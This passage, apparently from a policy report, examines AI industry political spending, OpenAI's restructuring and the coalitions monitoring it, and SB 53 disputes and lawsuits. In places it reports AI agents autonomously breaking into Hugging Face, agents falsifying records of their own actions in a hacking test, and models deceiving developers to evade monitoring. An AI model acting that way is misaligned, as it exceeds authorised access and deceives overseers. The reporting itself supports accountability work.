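It is unclear whether Leading the Future's adverts cost Bores the primary, though his defeat looks like the group's clearest success. He got about 35% of the vote to 39% for Micah Lasher, according to HR NEWS (2026). Public First had spent about $15 million on Bores's side, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million on Lasher's. HR NEWS also reports that many observers think the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation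 as Bores, Fortune (2026) reported, so even if the money did defeat Bores, it may not have gained its donors anything.

Leading the Future's main aim may be to make politicians wary of the AI industry rather than to win seats. It copied a crypto industry super PAC whose spending in 2024 made politicians in both parties wary of that industry. If a legislator quietly decides not to sponsor an AI bill, no filing will record it. Fear of voters could push legislators the other way, since two-thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Byron Donalds won the Florida governor's race with the network's help, then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

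A better test would compare how members the networks backed vote on AI bills with how similar members who received no money vote. Even that would be imperfect, because the networks choose candidates who already tend to agree with them.

The effect on donors is easier to see. Brockman dropped his second gift amid heavy pushback from OpenAI's staff after the Bores race. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000 to Think Big, distanced himself from the network in October and said he wouldn't donate again. OpenAI's staff could object to Brockman's donations because the law required them to be disclosed under his name. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that disclosure can have consequences, though press coverage of the race surely mattered more than any one tracker.

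### Lobbying

Lobbying costs less than elections but continues year-round. According to OpenSecrets, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $24 million. Think Big spent more than four times as much on its campaign against Bores as OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

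The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up what companies declare in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025 they put the technology industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers the whole digital sector, and nobody can separate out the AI portion.

It is hard to tell from these totals what a company wants. A developer that spends $1 million supporting a safety bill files much the same report as one that spends $1 million trying to defeat it. Groups that monitor climate lobbying therefore also read companies' letters and consultation responses, and AI watchdogs could do the same.

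### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it set up a team, later dissolved, to work on controlling future AI systems. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and study models, and researchers without enough of it can't run their experiments.

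In May 2024, soon after the team broke up, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its sources said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. The public learned of the shortfall from people who had worked at OpenAI, because the company had never published figures that anyone could check.

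The wording would have made the pledge hard to check in any case. Suppose Larkspur, the invented AI company, has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20% of it to safety research over four years. If it later has 1,000 units, the promised 20 are only 2% of the total. If it may also spread those 20 units over the four years, its safety team could get five in the last year, or 0.5% of the company's compute by then. Larkspur would have kept its promise, although many people would have taken it to mean a fifth of all its compute.

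### What a comparable figure would need

Anthropic, which HR NEWS described in October as about to attempt a record stock-market debut, has begun to submit securities filings. US accounting rules require companies to disclose only the total cost of research and development, not how much of it went on safety. A company could volunteer the safety figure in its filings, where it would deserve more trust than in a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in filings.

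Companies would have to agree on what counts as safety work for the figure to mean much. Suppose Larkspur spends $200 million on alignment research, $300 million on protecting its model weights, $400 million on safety tests and misuse filters, and $600 million on training its models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most people would count the alignment research. The training also makes the product better, so Larkspur would have paid for much of it anyway.

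They would also need the same denominator. If Larkspur spends $10 billion on research and development and $25 billion in total, the broadest definition of safety spending gives 15% of research and development spending, while the narrowest gives 0.8% of total spending. Both figures are accurate, and Larkspur would publicize the first. A useful standard would require companies to report each category separately, in dollars and compute, so that readers could add up the ones they care about. It would also require companies to compare safety spending with the current year's total, which OpenAI's pledge did not do.

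Finally, someone independent would have to check the figures. An ordinary financial auditor can confirm that Larkspur paid its researchers but not that their work was about safety. To confirm that, the auditor would need records of which teams used the company's computing clusters, and enough technical knowledge to check whether Larkspur had labelled a sample of projects honestly. Without that check, a company could double its reported safety spending by relabelling other projects as safety work.

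A law requiring all this may be a long way off, but a company could bind itself sooner. If a large developer wrote a minimum share of compute into its safety framework, SB 53 would probably require it to provide that share. Illinois's audits could later show whether it had done so.

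## Coalitions and the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which bound it far more tightly than any safety framework could. Its directors had a legal duty to put its mission before profit, and attorneys general, the state law officers who supervise charities, could enforce that duty. When OpenAI tried to free its business from the charity's control, two coalitions asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. The coalitions got part of what they wanted and now monitor whether OpenAI keeps to the terms.

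### What a coalition adds and what it costs

A coalition can put more pressure on an official than any of its members could alone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected politician, and the groups that petitioned him included the Teamsters and several major charitable foundations. A broad coalition is also harder to dismiss as self-interested than OpenAI's competitors are. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* recounts that two of those competitors also intervened: Meta wrote to Bonta against the restructuring, and Elon Musk tried to buy OpenAI. Coalition members can also share the cost of legal research and the risk of angering a rich company, which in this case subpoenaed several of its critics.

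The main drawback of a coalition is that every demand has to suit every member. If 50 groups must all approve a demand, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, all 50 will approve it only about 8% of the time. Real allies think alike, so their odds are better, but they still tend to drop or soften controversial demands. The groups that petitioned Bonta called OpenAI's retreat from open-source technology an illegal diversion of charitable assets. They added that there were meaningful arguments both for and against open-source AI, so groups on either side of that debate could sign.

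Getting approval from everyone also takes time. The second coalition, Not For Private Gain, partly avoided this delay by leaving its later letters to a small core group. More than 30 people and organisations signed its first letter, but only five people signed the follow-up it sent a week after OpenAI changed its plan. Finally, members and outsiders may disagree about who deserves credit for a success, which matters to groups that have to show results to donors.

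### What OpenAI wanted to change

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit business to raise money and gave the charity's board full control of it. OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised the charity everything above the cap. The charity would also decide what to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

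In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left. Investors then reportedly balked at nonprofit control, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. In late 2024 they invested another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business, as a scholar of nonprofits explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

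That December OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new company would run all of OpenAI's operations. The charity would own shares in it and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science.

### Two arguments from charity law

The coalition now called EyesOnOpenAI petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a civic group, led its more than 50 members. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relies on the rule that a charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose. It counts OpenAI's early research and staff among those assets, along with its donations. The petition argues that moving them into a business in 2019 was acceptable only because the charity's board controlled that business. It also argues that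 Altman's return showed the board's control no longer worked in practice, and that the new plan would end that control formally as well.

The petitioners wanted Bonta to sue. They asked him to halt the restructuring, have the charity's assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion (the amount Musk and his partners had bid for them), and move those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

Their precedent came from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers in California converted into for-profit companies. Regulators made them hand over the full value of their charitable assets to independent foundations. One of these, the California Wellness Foundation, was created when the insurer Health Net converted. Its chief executive signed the petition and said in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that Bonta had a similar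 opportunity with OpenAI.

The same month, Not For Private Gain wrote to Bonta and to Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several law professors. Musk was already suing OpenAI, but his case centred on breach of contract, according to Semafor's *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change*. The signatories instead relied on the charity's duty to the public.

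Not For Private Gain (2025) started from OpenAI's legal purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way of pursuing that purpose. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it, and they have no power to do things that clearly threaten it. The signatories argued that the directors couldn't sell control of a leading AI company at any price, because control is worth more to OpenAI's purpose than any amount of money, and no amount could now buy the same influence over how AGI develops. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 so that it could pursue other good causes.

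EyesOnOpenAI mainly wanted the money in independent hands, and Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, told Politico that the petition wasn't about stopping the conversion. Not For Private Gain, by contrast, wanted the charity to stay in control, and the health-care precedent is a weak guide to that question. A foundation can spend the proceeds of an insurer's sale on people's health, much the same purpose the insurer had served, but a rich foundation outside OpenAI would have little say over how the company trained or released its models.

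### OpenAI's reply and its change of plan

OpenAI said it intended to strengthen its nonprofit, telling the press, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work" (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition*, 2025). It also pointed to a commission it had just set up to advise on its philanthropy, but neither response addressed the point about control.

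OpenAI argued mainly that it needed capital. It said its rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, while its own structure stopped the board from directly considering the interests of those who financed its work. Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, and that OpenAI hadn't explained why simplifying its finances meant removing the charity's control.

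OpenAI did need money, because the charity's control would mean little if the company had no computing power. But later events support Not For Private Gain on the second point. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had the right to cut its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. The final deal left the charity with substantial powers, and SoftBank completed its investment two months later.

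On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain called this possibly a step in the right direction, but its follow-up letter explained why "control" could mean very little (Not For Private Gain, 2025). The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against shareholders' profits. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue them for neglecting that purpose, and nobody had done so in any reported case since Delaware created this kind of company over a decade earlier. If the charity only elected the directors, it couldn't order them to put the mission first. The attorneys general would also lose influence, because they supervise charities, not ordinary companies.

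The signatories suggested writing a primary duty to the mission into the new company's founding certificate and giving the charity the power to dismiss the company's directors. Blackwell was less impressed by the new plan because it still didn't make the charity independent of people seeking profit, according to his comment in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*.

### The October 2025 agreements

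OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first plan and the result, and the table draws on that comparison.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
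| Charity's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints directors, can dismiss them, and can veto safety decisions |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's founding certificate |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

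The most important clauses concern the charity's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets this committee halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But neither attorney general published a full definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how much the veto covers. It probably doesn't cover lobbying against a safety law, for example.

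The agreement also gives the attorney general rights that the coalitions lack. Senior company figures must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the charity must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. The coalitions didn't sign the agreement, so they almost certainly can't enforce it.

Both coalitions did only moderately well against their original demands. Not For Private Gain lost outright on the profit caps and on who governs AGI, and got limited versions of most of its other demands. EyesOnOpenAI wanted the charity's assets valued at $97.4 billion or more, and the charity's stake came to $130 billion, or 26% of the company. However, $97.4 billion was about 32% of OpenAI's reported value when the coalition petitioned, so the charity got a smaller share of a more valuable company. The assets also stayed with a charity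 whose board was almost identical to the company's.

### From campaign to monitoring

Not For Private Gain began monitoring as soon as the deal was done, and in November 2025 it named five things to watch over the next year: how directors handled their duties to both boards, whether the charity appointed a new independent director, whether it found its own chief executive, whether its safety committee had enough resources, and how much OpenAI told the public. The agreements are much easier to monitor than most voluntary commitments because many of their clauses have a deadline or name a specific power.

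By September 2026 it had assessed all 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026) reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The charity keeps its power to appoint the company's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
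| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | The company publishes an annual report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that no evidence of a breach is public. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments, would have given a company zero in that situation. OpenAI would have had far fewer passes under their rule, though the rule would make little sense for clauses about private meetings. Outsiders could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the concessions.

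The best news was that OpenAI's safety committee had used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company hadn't pushed back. The committee is therefore more than a formality, but Kolter didn't reveal enough for outsiders to tell which risks had worried it or how long the delays lasted. The public knows about the delays only because Musk's lawsuit went to trial.

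Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The charity had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. It was also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Kolter was the only director who sat on the charity's board but not the company's until 9 September, when OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there, to the charity's board only. The agreement required a second such director within a year. It refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but both coalitions seem to accept a new appointee. Nine of the charity's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If most of them put the company first, the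 charity's power to replace the company's directors is a weak check, because they would have to use it against themselves.

The company must also report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The agreement gives no date, but the natural deadline for the first report was late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the safety committee can veto, what resources it has, and whether the charity would keep its powers if the company sold shares to the public. There was no sign of the report in news coverage by early December, though OpenAI could have published it quietly. If OpenAI hasn't published it, this would be one of the easiest breaches for the attorneys general to prove.

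### EyesOnOpenAI's second campaign

On 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta a letter asking him to reopen the deal. It asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before any public share sale, and a review of whether the charity's board was independent enough. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), one of the coalition's concerns was that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

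The coalition also had reason to worry about how slowly the charity's money was reaching the public. The charity made $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year, as reported in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By September its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, so the pledge came to about 0.5%. A private foundation of that size would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion, which is ten times the pledge. That rule doesn't bind OpenAI's charity, and spending $10 billion well in a year would be very hard.

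In October 2026 a website called *OpenAI Report Card* graded the first year of the deal. EyesOnOpenAI apparently runs the site, which refers to the coalition's May letter as its own. It credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not their intent. It also draws on trial evidence about OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders own shares. For example, it lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and a board member all held stakes in the company.

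The site is less reliable on OpenAI's mission. It reports that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged. The two describe different texts. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax return. The agreement protects the purpose in OpenAI's legal certificate, which since 2020 had been to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Dropping "safely" may well reflect the company's priorities, but it didn't break the agreement.

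### Who deserves the credit

EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation, and says the investigation led OpenAI to abandon its original plan. The dates only partly support its claim to have helped drive the investigation. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start around spring 2024, about a year before the petition. The petitioners thanked him for having opened an investigation and attributed it to concerns that they "and others" had raised earlier, so civil society complaints may still have helped start it.

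Musk probably contributed too, without meaning to. In February 2025, two months before either coalition filed, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off his takeover bid. Some form of nonprofit control might therefore have survived without the coalitions, for reasons unrelated to the mission. His bid also gave the petitioners a minimum price for the charity's assets.

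Investors pushed for the charity to have less control, but their deadlines gave the attorneys general more leverage. A long delay could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, so it had good reason to make concessions rather than fight in court.

When OpenAI changed course in May 2025, it said it had decided to do so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general's offices. That suggests the coalitions influenced the decision, but "civic leaders" could also mean members of OpenAI's own advisory commission. The final terms are better evidence. In May, Not For Private Gain had asked for the new company's certificate to include a duty to the mission and for the charity to have the power to dismiss directors. The October deal included both, although the duty covered only safety and security. The attorneys general's lawyers could have thought of these terms themselves,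 but a detailed public letter from corporate law experts probably had some effect on them.

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit because only they could block the deal. The coalitions probably strengthened its terms and made it harder for Bonta and Jennings to settle quietly for less. OpenAI has also turned to the attorneys general for help, asking them in April 2026 to investigate Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

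The same approach would be much harder to use against other AI companies. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But no charity controls Anthropic or Google, so an attorney general can't use charity law to make either keep that promise. California can still use its other laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

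### Coalitions that ask only for a signature

Some coalitions ask their members only for a signature. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and senior OpenAI staff signed it. The statement contained nothing to prevent OpenAI from proposing, the following year, to remove its nonprofit parent's control over the business.

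The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 was more demanding, because it called for a ban that could not be lifted without scientific agreement and public support. Its signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. Such different people could agree partly because the statement left out how a ban would work, including who would enforce it and how to judge whether scientists agreed. EyesOnOpenAI, by contrast, had to name an official, show that he had the power to act and spell out what he should do.

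In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published another statement, "MisAnthropic", and Anthropic responded. A company can answer a statement the day it appears and then move on, whereas OpenAI has had to deal with Not For Private Gain for more than a year. But statements are easy to produce, and they can show politicians that a position has supporters on both the left and the right, which would be hard to do with a 29-page petition on charity law.

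## From watchdog complaint to court

The coalitions that fought OpenAI's restructuring relied on charity law, which doesn't apply to most AI companies, but California's SB 53 covers every large developer of frontier models. Since January 2026, a company that departs from its own safety framework may be breaking the law, so a watchdog that documents the departure can take its finding to an official who can sue.

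### What SB 53 requires and who enforces it

Some of SB 53's duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning any company over the law's computing threshold. Others apply only to large developers, which also exceed its revenue threshold. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them these main duties:

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
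| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside testers | At or before release |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | To the state within 15 days of discovery; to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
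| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones must also not mislead people about whether they follow their framework | Always |

Only large developers face penalties for breaking these duties. The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is and can reach $1 million, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

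Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. Public records law doesn't cover these reports, so a watchdog can't check what a company told the state. The office will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. SB 53 has no equivalent channel for complaints that a company ignored its framework. A watchdog can write to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't require a reply.

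The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so it probably didn't count as a loss of control. It might have fitted better under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided that nobody was testing for deception and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents in the July attack had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions during a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI arguably had something to report. In August OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

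### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had last revised in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company wasn't sure the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

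The dispute centres on a list of safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for models with High cyber capability. The list includes strong security, protection against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. Because the list sets no further condition, The Midas Project took the High rating to be enough to trigger the requirement.

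OpenAI replied that a second condition applied. It wrote in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. The quoted phrase appears in the framework's description of the risks, not in the list of safeguards beside it. In that description, OpenAI warned that a model with both abilities could get past the company's controls. OpenAI argues that a model that can't create this risk doesn't need a safeguard against it.

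Two other clauses give OpenAI some support. One requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the "associated risk" of a High model, and a model without autonomy may present little of that risk. The other, a separate entry on long-range autonomy, proposes a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this ability and is also High in cybersecurity, biology or AI self-improvement. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating already triggered misalignment safeguards, but it would still matter for the other two categories, so it doesn't settle the question.

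The framework's appendix on misaligned models is worse for OpenAI. It lists several ways for the company to show that its safeguards are good enough. One is to show that the model can't act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy tests. On this reading, OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy if it wants to rely on it. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. The appendix is only illustrative, which leaves OpenAI some room to argue.

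The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading requires the safeguards unless OpenAI can show that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's requires them only if there is evidence that the model has it. OpenAI had been more cautious about hacking, where it assumed the model had dangerous abilities because it couldn't rule them out.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, cites two other commentators who agreed. All of them already favoured stricter oversight, so a judge might be less sure.

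### What evidence would settle it

OpenAI's internal records would help most. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release, and its records might show whether staff were already applying the autonomy condition or adopted it shortly before the launch. OpenAI's statement that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous is consistent with either. The attorney general could subpoena these records, but a watchdog can't.

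An investigator would also need to know how widely OpenAI used the model internally, because the disputed clause doesn't depend on public release. The system card describes a monitoring system for all internal use of Codex with standard tools, which suggests wide use, but the card gives no figures.

The published evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The model also solved 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thought the results suggested better long-horizon autonomy. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

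OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring reviewed activity only after it happened and wouldn't be adequate for a full safeguards report on internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI probably broke it.

An honest misreading might not be a defence, because SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith but doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. Good faith could still lower the penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By early December there was no public sign that the office had acted on the allegation.

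After the Hugging Face hack, the Midas Project and Encode told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, the company announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls.

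### The missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI had a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May. OpenAI (2026) described it as explaining how the company's practices meet new legal requirements, and the document states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause disputed in February, remains in use as the company's own policy.

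If OpenAI ignored that clause today, the attorney general would probably find it harder to penalise the company for breaking its framework. Anthropic had similarly separated its detailed policy from its legal one. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban isn't limited to one document. A company that published a detailed safety policy and secretly ignored it could still be penalised.

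OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each except manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its main releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The complaint appears in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune report.

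OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it published its risk assessment results in its system cards and frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under that framework. Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

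For cyberattacks, the missing tiers are mostly a labelling problem, because the new framework's Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the older definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. A reader can therefore work out that GPT-5.6 belongs in Tier 2 and Astra in Tier 3. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no matching rating. Its category for AI self-improvement covers part of the risk, but the new tiers also depend on whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. Astra's documents describe a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. Without a tier, outsiders can't tell whether this is the level of protection OpenAI's framework requires, an omission that is especially awkward after the Hugging Face attack.

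The complaint combines two possible violations. The first is that OpenAI may not have assessed the models against its tiers, which would break its framework. OpenAI has a fairly good defence here, because the framework promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The second is that OpenAI may have assessed the models but not published the results. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of assessments it carried out under its framework, so if OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, a summary that omits it looks incomplete. A court would also have to consider the framework's own section on model reporting.

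If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the most OpenAI could owe would be $3 million.

### How nonprofits can sue

Nonprofits can't collect SB 53's penalties, but some have gone to court without waiting for the attorney general to act. Two groups of plaintiffs and the state sued in San Francisco Superior Court within about two months.

| | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) | Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two others | State of California |
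|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | September | 12 November | 16 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI | OpenAI |
| Main allegation | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The companies build systems they know they can't control | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public |
| Order sought | No access to others' computers without permission; safer development | No development or release of new models | Changes to business practices; surrender of profits |

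California's unfair competition law is the most useful law for suits like these. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another law, even one that gives private plaintiffs no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff base an unfair competition claim on the ban on selling cigarettes to minors.

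A nonprofit could try the same with SB 53 by asking a judge to order a company to follow its own safety framework, without seeking a penalty. The clause that reserves lawsuits for the attorney general mentions only the penalty, and another clause in AGORA's text of the law preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A company would reply that legislators clearly wanted one enforcer. The nonprofit's argument is untested, but if it succeeded, watchdogs could enforce safety frameworks themselves.

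The other main route is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Local governments brought that case, but a private plaintiff has to show a special injury, different from what everyone else suffers, which is hard for a nonprofit that fears a catastrophe affecting all of humanity.

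### Standing from diverted staff and money

Standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, normally requires that the plaintiff has itself been harmed. California voters tightened the rule for unfair competition cases in 2004, so private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. The nonprofits weren't hacked, but LASST argues that the attack diverted its resources from other work because it had to explain the facts and dangers to officials, other civil society groups and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

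The leading case on this theory is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, said it had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network. The California Supreme Court ruled that staff time can count as lost money if the organisation has a genuine mission that predates the dispute, the practice threatens that mission, and the spending is separate from the lawsuit and preparations for it.

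Suppose a children's charity finds that a chatbot from Larkspur, the invented AI company, gives dangerous advice. Its staff spend 100 hours helping worried parents and 60 hours preparing to sue. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the charity can claim a loss of $4,000 for helping the parents and nothing for preparing to sue. If the staff would have spent those 100 hours advising parents about Larkspur anyway, it is doubtful that the charity lost anything.

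That last point is probably OpenAI's best argument against LASST, because teaching officials about dangerous technology sounds like the ordinary work of a group with that name. To answer it, LASST would need to show what its staff had planned to do and what they gave up. Public Citizen, which campaigns on many subjects besides AI, might find it easier to show that work on AI had taken staff away from something else.

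Standing is harder to establish in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that a group can't create standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against a policy. That rule doesn't bind California's state courts, so San Francisco Superior Court is a sensible place for the nonprofits to file.

### The companies' other defences

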